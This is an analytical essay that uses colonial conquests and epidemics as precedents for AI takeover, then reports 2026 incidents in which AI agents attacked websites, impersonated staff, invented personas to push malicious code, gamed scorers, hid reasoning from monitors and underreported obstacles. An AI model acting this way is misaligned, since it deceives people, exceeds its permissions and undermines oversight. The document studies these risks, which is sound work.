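Jones points out that similar peoples suffered different losses, so a lack of immunity can't explain everything. The population fell by 98% on the coast of Peru and by 71% in the Peruvian highlands. The Navajo population grew after Europeans arrived, while the people of the Bahamas died out. Jones thinks this variation most likely reflects social conditions, including how densely people lived and how well they ate before contact, and how far colonists intruded on their lives. Climate may explain part of it, though, because mosquitoes spread malaria and yellow fever more easily in warm lowlands.

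The dates of population declines help to separate their causes. On Hispaniola, the population fell from 60,000 in 1508 to about 26,000 by 1514, when the Spanish divided the remaining workers among themselves. Smallpox did not reach the island until 1518. Other infections may have contributed, but by then many islanders had died of hunger or forced labour in the gold mines. In the Jemez region of New Mexico, Matthew Liebmann and colleagues (2016) estimated that the population fell by 87%. The Spanish first came there in 1541, but most of the decline followed the founding of missions in the 1620s, which brought people into daily contact with Europeans.

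*Beyond Germs* (2015), a collection edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, likewise argues that across North America, slavery, war, displacement and hunger killed people directly and also made epidemics worse. Kelton had earlier traced how English traders in the south-east encouraged slave raids. The raids drove people into crowded, fortified towns and connected communities that had rarely met, and smallpox swept through the region in the late 1690s.

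Harsh conditions could also kill people with long experience of Old World diseases. About 80% of the English colonists at Jamestown died between 1607 and 1625, many of them from hunger and the illnesses that came with it.

Colonial rule also made recovery harder. Newson stresses that epidemics killed many adults of child-bearing age, and that survivors in small communities struggled to find new partners. People under colonial rule had fewer children as well as shorter lives. Even without a major epidemic, a population that shrinks by 1% a year halves in 70 years, and one that shrinks by 2.3% a year loses 90% in a century. In Mexico the Native population began to grow again in the 1620s and 1630s, but in Peru only after 1750. Survivors acquired immunity in both places, so immunity alone can't explain why Peru's recovery began more than a century later.

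Disease remains a major cause despite these findings. Epidemics sometimes reached communities before Europeans did, and no other cause can account for so many deaths over so wide an area. The critics' strongest point is that disease and colonial rule multiplied each other's effects, so nobody can divide the 90% between them.

### Where the diseases were different

In tropical Africa, disease gave the existing inhabitants an advantage. Malaria and yellow fever killed newcomers, while adults who had grown up there had usually acquired some immunity, and many people had inherited protection against malaria through the sickle-cell trait. The historian Philip Curtin calculated that British soldiers in Sierra Leone between 1817 and 1836 died at 483 per 1,000 a year, compared with about 15 per 1,000 in Britain. Europeans traded along the coast for four centuries but controlled little of the interior.

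Quinine made malaria less deadly to Europeans in Africa. About a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger in 1841 died. In 1854 the crew of another expedition took quinine every day, and all of them survived. European powers ruled roughly a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and nearly all of it by 1914. Medicine was only part of the reason, because they had also acquired steamships and machine guns, and strong African states had kept Europeans out of many places regardless of malaria. The Cape, at the southern tip of the continent, had no malaria. Dutch settlers arrived there in 1652, and in 1713 smallpox killed a large share of the Khoekhoe, the herders whose land the settlers were taking.

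Asian societies shared most of Europe's diseases, and no collapse on the American scale followed the arrival of European ships. Some states, such as Japan after the 1630s, kept Europeans at a distance for a long time. But the British East India Company came to control most of India between 1757 and the 1850s, directly or through local princes. Terrible famines occurred under British rule, but Indians always made up more than 99% of the population, and they regained their independence in 1947.

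In the Americas, Europeans took political control and replaced many of the people already living there. In India, they took control without the help of new diseases but did not replace the population. Europeans rarely replaced a population unless disease had first reduced it.

Pacific islanders suffered severe epidemics, but their political outcomes differed widely. Hawaii may have had 800,000 people in 1778, although many estimates are much lower. In 1885 there were only 40,000 Native Hawaiians. Their monarchy still lasted until 1893, when a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew it. Fiji's chiefs handed their islands to Britain in 1874, a few months before measles arrived and killed up to a quarter of the population, so the epidemic can't have caused the handover. Indigenous Fijians kept most of their land, while Native Hawaiians lost most of theirs.

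Samoa comes closest to an experiment. In November 1918 a ship carrying influenza reached Western Samoa, and its New Zealand administrators let the passengers land. More than a fifth of the population died. The governor of nearby American Samoa enforced a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. The two populations had the same ancestry and lacked the same immunity, so the difference in deaths came from how officials handled quarantine. The epidemic also did not determine who would rule. Western Samoa became independent in 1962, and American Samoa is still a territory of the United States.

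### What disease explains, and its counterpart in AI

Disease was the main immediate cause of the population collapse in the Americas, and it largely explains why settlers and their descendants came to outnumber Native Americans across most of the two continents. It explains less about how Europeans took control. When Cortés defeated the Aztecs in 1521, smallpox had killed perhaps 30–50% of Mexico's people, and most of the eventual 90% decline was still to come. The survivors vastly outnumbered the Spanish. An epidemic can also weaken a society by killing its leaders and disrupting its armies, but something else must have helped such a small force win.

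A forecaster should therefore not use the 90% figure to estimate what more capable newcomers do to the people already there. India is the better precedent for loss of control, because its rulers changed without a collapse in population. It is also more hopeful, since Indians eventually regained control. However, the British depended on Indian soldiers, taxes and labour, and AI might one day not need people for anything.

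The most direct counterpart to smallpox would be an engineered pathogen. AI systems can't catch human diseases, so they would be even better protected from it than the Spanish were from smallpox. Smallpox crossed the Atlantic by accident, but someone would have to design and release an engineered pathogen. The American epidemics therefore show how much damage such a pathogen could do, but they don't help us estimate how likely anyone is to make one.

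Acquired immunity offers a looser analogy to AI. People who deal with weak AI systems first may learn to recognise their tricks and build defences, much as children who survived measles were immune to it as adults. These defences would not help against later systems that used different methods, just as surviving smallpox did not protect people in Mexico from *cocoliztli*.

Malaria held Europeans back from conquering Africa for about four centuries. After quinine came into regular use, they took almost the whole continent in only about 60 years. AI's present dependence on people to run power stations and repair machines is a similar barrier. It protects humans without any effort on their part, as malaria protected Africans.

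## Weapons, allies and institutions in colonial contact

Smallpox killed a large share of Mexico's people in 1520, but most were still alive the next year, when about a thousand Spaniards and a huge army of allies captured the Aztec capital. Writers who compare AI to the conquistadors care more about that victory than about the epidemic, because it looks like a small group of newcomers taking over a society thousands of times its size. Its relevance to AI depends on who did the fighting, why they took part, and how often similar expeditions failed.

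### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others on his way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. There he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage. Cortés had no legal authority for the expedition, and the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited the survivors. But in the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, and they retreated to Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs.

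Cortés returned with his allies and thirteen brigantines, small armed galleys that could defeat canoes and stop food from reaching Tenochtitlan. His men built them about 50 miles away, and allies carried them in pieces over rough country to the lake. The city surrendered on 13 August 1521 after a siege of about three months.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532, as a civil war between two brothers was ending. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet him in Cajamarca. The Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa's guards, captured him, and took a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold before executing him in 1533. Pizarro then allied with local leaders, occupied the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. In 1536 Manco rebelled and besieged Cuzco for a year.

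The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted ports rather than empires, because fortified harbours would let Portugal control much of the Indian Ocean's trade. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. When he attacked Malacca, a rich port in what is now Malaysia, his men turned back war elephants with pikes. They then built a fortress, whose defenders held out in 1568 against a besieging force ten times their number.

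Most of the numbers in the table come from Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). The higher figure for Cortés's allies and the range for his opponents come from Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020).

| Battle or siege | Europeans | Local allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malacca, 1511 | About 1,000 | A few hundred | Nearly 20 times as many |
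| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | 904 | About 75,000, or as many as 200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 167 | None | 5,000–6,000 |
| Cuzco, 1536–37 | 190 | Under 1,000 at first, later over 4,000 | Over 100,000 |

By Hoffman's figures, Europeans made up about 1.2% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The historian Matthew Restall puts their share below 1% in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). He says most of the attackers were subjects of the Aztec Empire who had turned against it.

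Restall also rejects the idea that Cortés ruled Mexico once the capital fell. The states best placed to dominate the region were Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, a leading Aztec city that had split from the empire. Campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years, and indigenous soldiers still outnumbered the Spaniards fighting beside them. In Peru, the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

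The image of an astonishing victory against the odds comes largely from veterans who wrote to promote themselves. According to Kirkus Reviews, most of the story that Moctezuma meekly surrendered comes from a letter Cortés wrote to persuade the king of Spain to forgive an illegal expedition.

### Technology, alliances and deference

Hoffman, an economic historian, thinks technology best explains Europe's conquests. He defines technology broadly to include steel weapons, cannons, armed ships and forts, as well as the training and discipline that made them effective. Disease gave Europeans no advantage in Asia and held them back in Africa. Yet they controlled 35% of the world's land by 1800 and 84% by 1914, counting Europe itself and former colonies.

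Gunpowder originated in China, so Hoffman also has to explain why Europeans pulled ahead. His answer is that Europe's rulers fought one another in a kind of tournament, in which, as Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) puts it, spending more on fighting improves the odds of winning. In the simplest contest of this kind, two rulers compete for a prize worth P, and each ruler's chance of winning equals their share of all the military resources used. If each unit of resources costs one ruler c₁ and the other c₂, they will together use:

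*total military resources = P / (c₁ + c₂)*

Suppose two rulers compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of military effort costs either ruler 1. Each will use 25 units, or 50 if better tax collection halves the cost for both. Neither ruler becomes more likely to win, but both armies gain more experience and improve their weapons, so they pull ahead of armies outside the contest.

This effect required more than frequent war. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* quotes the economist Dietz Vollrath's summary of Hoffman's conditions, which also include heavy spending and the use of gunpowder in particular. Eighteenth-century India had constant wars, and its rulers quickly adopted new weapons, but most of the innovations came from Europe. If AI companies and governments are in a similar contest, each may build more powerful systems just to keep up with its rivals, and many people who never took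 part may also lose control as a result.

Hoffman accepts that Cortés needed allies, but thinks their support is evidence of how much technology mattered. The Tlaxcalans could not defeat the Aztecs alone, but the Spaniards, with horses, steel and cannons, could open a gap in the Aztec lines for thousands of allies to exploit. Hoffman points out that every state of the period had internal enemies, and that the Spaniards were divided too, with some assassinating Pizarro. A few hundred foreigners could exploit such divisions only if they looked likely to win.

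Restall recounts that in late June 1521 the defenders of Tenochtitlan captured 68 Spaniards, roughly a tenth of those present, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home, then returned in July when the defenders were retreating. The allies backed whoever seemed to be winning, as Hoffman's argument implies, but Cortés could not have taken the city without them.

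The political scientist Jason Sharman gives weapons a much smaller role. *Myths of military revolution* (Sharman, 2018) points out that the changes that transformed war within Europe were absent from its expeditions overseas. European states fought one another with mass armies of drilled musketeers but sent only small forces abroad. Sharman argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by winning local support and especially by deferring to powerful states. In much of Asia and Africa, they needed a ruler's permission to open a trading post. The publisher's summary of his later book, *Empires of the Weak* (London Review Bookshop), also lists disease in the Americas and control of the sea among the reasons for European expansion.

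Reviewers have found cases that Sharman's explanation doesn't cover well. StrategyPage's review objects that he doesn't explain how the British built a large territorial empire in India during the eighteenth century. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak* notes that Spain's control of the Philippines was deeper and came earlier than other Europeans' control of their Asian possessions.

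Hoffman's best evidence comes from naval warfare and the Americas, and Sharman's from the large states of Asia and Africa, so both can be partly right. Europeans took territory where they had a large advantage or divided opponents to exploit, and they usually deferred to local rulers where they had neither. If so, good behaviour by a weak newcomer is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. The British East India Company, which later ruled most of India, began by petitioning the Mughal emperor for trading rights.

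### What the conquerors built

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001) that the institutions Europeans set up in their colonies depended on whether settlers could survive there. In healthy places such as New Zealand, many settlers arrived and demanded courts and property rights like those at home. In places where disease killed most Europeans, such as the Congo, a few officials organised the extraction of rubber, minerals and labour. The economists also argued that these institutions outlasted colonial rule and still affect incomes.

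"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" tested whether institutions explain differences in income among 64 former colonies. It used the death rates of early European soldiers, sailors and bishops to predict how safe property is from seizure in each country today, then used that prediction to explain income. The method works only if those death rates affect present incomes solely through institutions. The paper estimated that the difference in institutions between Nigeria and Chile was enough to make Chile about seven times richer, while Chile was actually about eleven times richer.

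In 2012 the economist David Albouy reported that the data for 36 of the 64 countries used death rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also combined death rates for soldiers in barracks with those for forced labourers and for soldiers on campaign, who died much faster. When Albouy allowed for these problems, the link between death rates and institutions became too weak to give reliable estimates. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that Albouy had discarded more than half the sample, and that the link was robust once they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates. The size of the effect remains in doubt, but historians can document the contrast between colonies of settlement and colonies of extraction without measuring it.

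Colonies with good institutions were not necessarily better for indigenous people. Courts in New Zealand and the United States protected settlers' property, much of which was land they had taken from indigenous people. In extractive colonies, Europeans exploited local people but needed them alive to work and pay taxes. An AI that wanted land and energy but not human labour would be more like the settlers.

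### A small force with a modest lead

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, used the three conquests to answer people who thought that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He argued that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world even if:

1. it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and power
2. its technology and its strategic and diplomatic skill are better, but not much better
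3. it knows very little about the world when it begins
4. its members are fighting among themselves.

On the second point, Kokotajlo noted that armoured Spaniards could still be killed and that the Portuguese often fought enemies with similar equipment. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He guessed that the conquistadors' other advantage was cunning, which they owed to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas had never dealt with such people.

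By the same argument, an AI might take over without miraculous weapons if it had better software for drones, hacking and propaganda, and enough skill to win human followers. Kokotajlo suggested that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and that the advisers might be the real rulers by the end of the war. In Mexico, the Spaniards eventually broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. The Tlaxcalans had good reason in 1521 to think they were using Cortés against an old enemy, and a government that used AI against a rival might make the same mistake.

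The weakest part of the argument is its claim that a modest lead was enough. Cortés and Pizarro overthrew empires, but their lead in weapons was large. Native American armies had no steel, cavalry or guns, and some military historians describe their weapons as thousands of years behind those of Eurasia. Hoffman regards swords and lances in the hands of horsemen as Pizarro's greatest advantage. The Portuguese under Albuquerque had a much smaller lead over their enemies, but they took only ports. None of the three cases therefore shows a modest lead overcoming a large society. British India may come closer, but that conquest took about a century and relied mainly on Indian soldiers.

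### The objection from disease

Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. He argued that it had shattered the American societies, and that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until much later because people there were not vulnerable in the same way. He thought Albuquerque was just one successful commander among many. If disease was decisive, the conquests show little about the power of a small lead in technology or strategy, and their lesson for AI is about engineered pandemics.

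Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that the Aztecs and Incas would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards after losing 90% of their people. In that case a small force could take over a region 1,000 times its size rather than 10,000 times. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by far more than 90%.

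The timing of the deaths supports Kokotajlo's view of Mexico. The 90% population decline took many decades, and smallpox struck Tenochtitlan only at the end of 1520, after Cortés had seized Moctezuma and won over Tlaxcala. The epidemic killed Moctezuma's successor, which left an inexperienced ruler in charge. It also killed leaders among Cortés's allies, and he replaced them with people loyal to him. Enough Aztec warriors survived to fight for three months. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war, but Hoffman reports doubts that smallpox arrived before Pizarro.

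Kokotajlo at first narrowed his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three history books, he withdrew that limit and wrote that his original claims were correct. He was probably right that disease had not decided the outcome, but disruption can have other causes. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, and Cortés found an empire full of resentful subjects. Neither case shows that a small force could have defeated a united society. Limiting the conclusion to disrupted societies may not be much comfort, since countries today are also divided and might see AI as a way to defeat one another.

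### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied that he had chosen only convenient examples. He argued that luck or individual genius was an unlikely explanation, because his three conquerors came from the same small region within a few decades. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was no region comparable to the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He had predicted from the first two cases that a third must exist, went looking for it, and first heard of Albuquerque on the morning he began the essay.

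A search for a third success would miss the many expeditions that failed. In 1528 Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, marched into Florida with about 300 men. Eight years later, four survivors reached Spanish settlements in Mexico. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and over 200 horses. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, so he had the weapons and experience that Kokotajlo credits for the earlier victories. He spent three years fighting his way through what is now the south-eastern United States and died beside the Mississippi. About half his men reached Mexico, and they left no colony behind.

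In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their commander, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and knew how the Spaniards fought. After another Mapuche victory in 1598, the Spaniards abandoned seven towns south of the Biobío River. The Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army completed its conquest of their land in 1883. The Portuguese also suffered defeats. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, and Chinese fleets defeated Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522.

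The difference between Peru and Florida was partly political. The historian Alistair Hennessy notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and forest peoples remained unconquered for centuries. By capturing an emperor, Pizarro gained some control over officials, labourers and tax collectors who were used to obeying one. De Soto met many separate chiefdoms, so he could not take over the region by seizing one chief. A country that ran its money, electricity and communications through a few connected AI systems might be as vulnerable as the Incas were, because whoever controlled those systems would control much of the country.

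Incumbents also fared better when they had time to adopt Western weapons and methods. Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, and in 1896 his army of about 100,000 met an Italian force of about 17,000 at Adwa and killed or captured more than half of it. Japan had to open its ports to American ships in the 1850s and accept unequal treaties. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, its government copied Western armies, factories and schools, and by 1905 Japan had defeated China and Russia. By Hoffman's account, in 1914 it was the only power outside Europe and the United States that would dare to stand up to Europe's armies and navies.

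These cases are consistent with Kokotajlo's claim, which was only that such conquests are occasionally possible, but they mean that his three examples can't show how often such attempts succeed. They also suggest that resistance requires time to learn how the newcomer operates and the ability to copy its methods. The Mapuche had decades to adapt, and Ethiopia and Japan could buy weapons from one European power to use against another. People may similarly be able to use weaker AI systems against stronger ones, if the weaker systems remain under their control and the stronger ones don't improve too fast.

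### Conquest without extermination

Colonial rule was often murderous, but most conquered peoples survived as subjects. Hoffman cites estimates of 8 to 10 million Native Americans in Spanish America in the 1570s, compared with about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry. The conquerors lived on the tribute and forced labour of the people they ruled, so they had little to gain from exterminating them. The conquests are therefore mainly precedents for displacement and loss of control rather than extinction.

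People who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have argued over the same comparison. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that a visit by aliens would go much as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, argue that both this fear and the opposite hope, that any long-lived civilisation must have become peaceful, rest on popular and politically slanted versions of human history. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, describe a wide range of helpful, neutral and harmful outcomes, and criticise many writers for assuming a single outcome that reflects their own hopes or fears. They point out that if the aliens were much more advanced than us, the result would depend mainly on what the aliens wanted.

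This criticism doesn't undermine Kokotajlo's main point, which is about what a small force can do, whatever its motives. It is a stronger objection to the view that AI will behave like a conquistador. Cortés and Pizarro wanted gold, land, status and converts, and their history can't show that an AI would want anything similar. But researchers can look for an AI's motives directly, because AI systems, unlike aliens, are already here to study.

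## What tests and incidents show about AI systems

On 20 October 2026, about 40 AI agents began searching the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for administrators' login details and private records of a mathematics test. An agent is an AI model with software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running programs or visiting websites. Trajectory Labs, the company that ran these agents, had asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. It had not told them to attack a website or pose as anyone. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the agents sent Epoch 487 messages in three hours and in some claimed to be Epoch employees.

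Trajectory Labs then gave the agents a copy of the site to work on, but within days some reached the real site again. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not verify this.

The agents sought access and deceived people because both seemed useful for the task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. This gives the new-species view some support, but Trajectory Labs chose an impossible task to see whether agents would misbehave. We therefore can't infer from the episode how often agents would misbehave in ordinary work, or whether these agents would have had any interest in Epoch without the task.

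### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident happened in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, a group that tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

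Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, hoping to pass anyway. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined because it would help the others. Some ran experiments to get useful results for the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

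Steinhardt found that coordinated groups were responsible for many of the worst catastrophes in history, and these agents formed a coordinated group without anyone asking them to. It isn't clear how much OpenAI's training had prepared them to do this. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to work with other agents in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

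The share of agents that misbehaved depends on which agents we count. The attackers were about 58% of the agents that exchanged messages, but at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Most of the others never found the group, but agents that did usually joined in. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board at the height of the attack, over 90% took part.

OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, so the results may not apply to commercial products. The investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on that model, and the investigators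 could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute

On 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

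Nine of the 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran the challenge 43 times with Mythos 5 and 35 times with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the shares are 21% and 3%. Neither share is a reliable rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. That mistake can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

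AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and its technical report says clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. AISI is also unsure whether the agents thought the whole exercise was fictional. The evidence is mixed, but Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the models seemed at one point to recognise that they were using the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

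Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between July and September, in which models had internet access by mistake during cyber tests. In one, Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. It may have mistaken the business for the target. In another, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then withdrew. Agents built on OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Google models have now attacked real systems during tests, so the cause is unlikely to be one company's training methods.

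### Behaviour outside tests

Agents have misbehaved in everyday use at OpenAI as well as in tests with impossible tasks and missing safeguards. People therefore can't count on avoiding most of the danger by not recreating those test conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during staff use in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved its monitoring and then let some staff use the model again.

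In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to help models resist hidden instructions planted by attackers. If so, developers created an unforeseen problem while fixing another.

These two cases weaken the argument that deliberate design makes AI predictable. But they fit the new-technology view in one respect, because the company noticed a fault, studied it and changed the product, as aircraft makers do after an accident. One of the Hugging Face investigators was less confident that people will always be able to learn this way. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, the investigator called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

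Tests are becoming a less reliable guide to how models behave in ordinary use, because models often recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The new model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at keeping its written reasoning from revealing misbehaviour to monitors. The two models did about equally well on most tests of whether models behave as intended.

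Hendrycks predicted that traits developers don't want could spread as AI systems evolve, and these changes fit that prediction. But the comparison covers only two models from one company, and a change in training could explain the differences without any natural selection.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual to please its developers, or worse because nothing real seems to be at stake. OpenAI has found some evidence of the second. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), models that paid more attention to how they were being assessed heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Test results may therefore exaggerate some dangers and hide others.

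### Tasks and lasting goals

AISI concluded that its agents broke the rules to complete their assigned task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The known incidents mostly fit that description. An agent trying to pass a test had a reason to deceive people, but it might have had none with a different task.

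None of these incidents establishes that any AI system has a lasting goal, meaning one it keeps across tasks and pursues even when nobody has asked it to. They do show that agents can keep a project going without one. At AISI, later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, and at OpenAI, agents shared results that others could use after the agents that shared them had stopped. A group project could therefore outlast every agent in it, as a company can outlast its employees.

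Stuart Russell, who called the second-species argument the gorilla problem, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He was using the phrase more narrowly than in most of the debate about existential risk, where it means that humanity loses control of the main course of events. A United Nations scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI lost control of its agents in this sense, and Russell said that they had taken over a large part of its computing infrastructure. Humanity did not lose control in the broader sense. A failure like OpenAI's could lead to that, but only if it lasted much longer and affected far more than a company's computers.

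### Why incident counts are not base rates

Published counts of how often AI agents act against their operators' intentions vary widely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, recorded about 340 loss-of-control incidents (11.3 a day) in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents, found only 59 between July 2025 and September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that California's attorney general cited 80 in a lawsuit against OpenAI alone.

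These groups evidently count different things, and nobody has published how many times agents were used in total, which we would need to calculate a base rate of incidents. A rising count may also reflect more use of AI or greater openness. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, described the first reports under a new disclosure policy. That policy would have raised the count even if agents were behaving no worse.

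Incident reports often lack the facts researchers need. Manifold found that only 24% of incidents came with a full account of the cause and only 12% with the exact model and version. The median delay between an incident and its disclosure was 70 days. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside groups deeper access to its systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. That research bears more directly on whether AI systems have lasting goals than a count of incidents does.

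### Copying, resources and survival

The case for treating AI as a population is stronger if there are many agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch's estimate that nearly 2 billion could soon exist. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models, whereas the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's argument would each be as capable as a person. People would decide how many agents to run. The estimate is about how much work AI could do and is not evidence that agents can multiply on their own.

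AISI has tested some of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as obtaining money and computing power. Success rates on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. At the end of 2025, AISI still judged that a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had not seen a model make one spontaneously. A model can pass separate tests of each skill and still fail to combine them when people are trying to stop it. But AISI's judgement was about models that are now a year old, so it may not hold for newer ones.

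Some evidence suggests that AI agents take resources without permission. In December 2025, researchers working on ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to use computing power to mine cryptocurrency, a form of digital money. The case was small and doesn't show that the model had any plan for the money. Even so, its behavior is closer to an animal foraging for itself than to a car burning the fuel its driver bought.

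The agents look least like a new species in how they survive. All the agents in these incidents ran on computers that people had built, powered and paid for. When AISI discovered what its agents were doing, it stopped every run within an hour. At OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face had faded by 12 July because many agents' runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and because the attack had revealed little about the scorer.

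The OpenAI case is less reassuring than the AISI one because OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its network until 19 July. Its agents stopped attacking Hugging Face without anyone stopping them, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. People could have ended both the attack and the intrusion, but only after noticing them. Even an agent that could never survive without human help could do great damage before anyone noticed.

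### How much AI research still needs people

AI companies are trying to reduce one kind of dependence by using AI to develop better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives figures for different kinds of work:

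| Kind of work | Share that agents finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI made these measurements itself and warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Agents also make mistakes in work that looks finished, so people still have to check it closely.

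People also supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers who handled the first and largest stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas while talking with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

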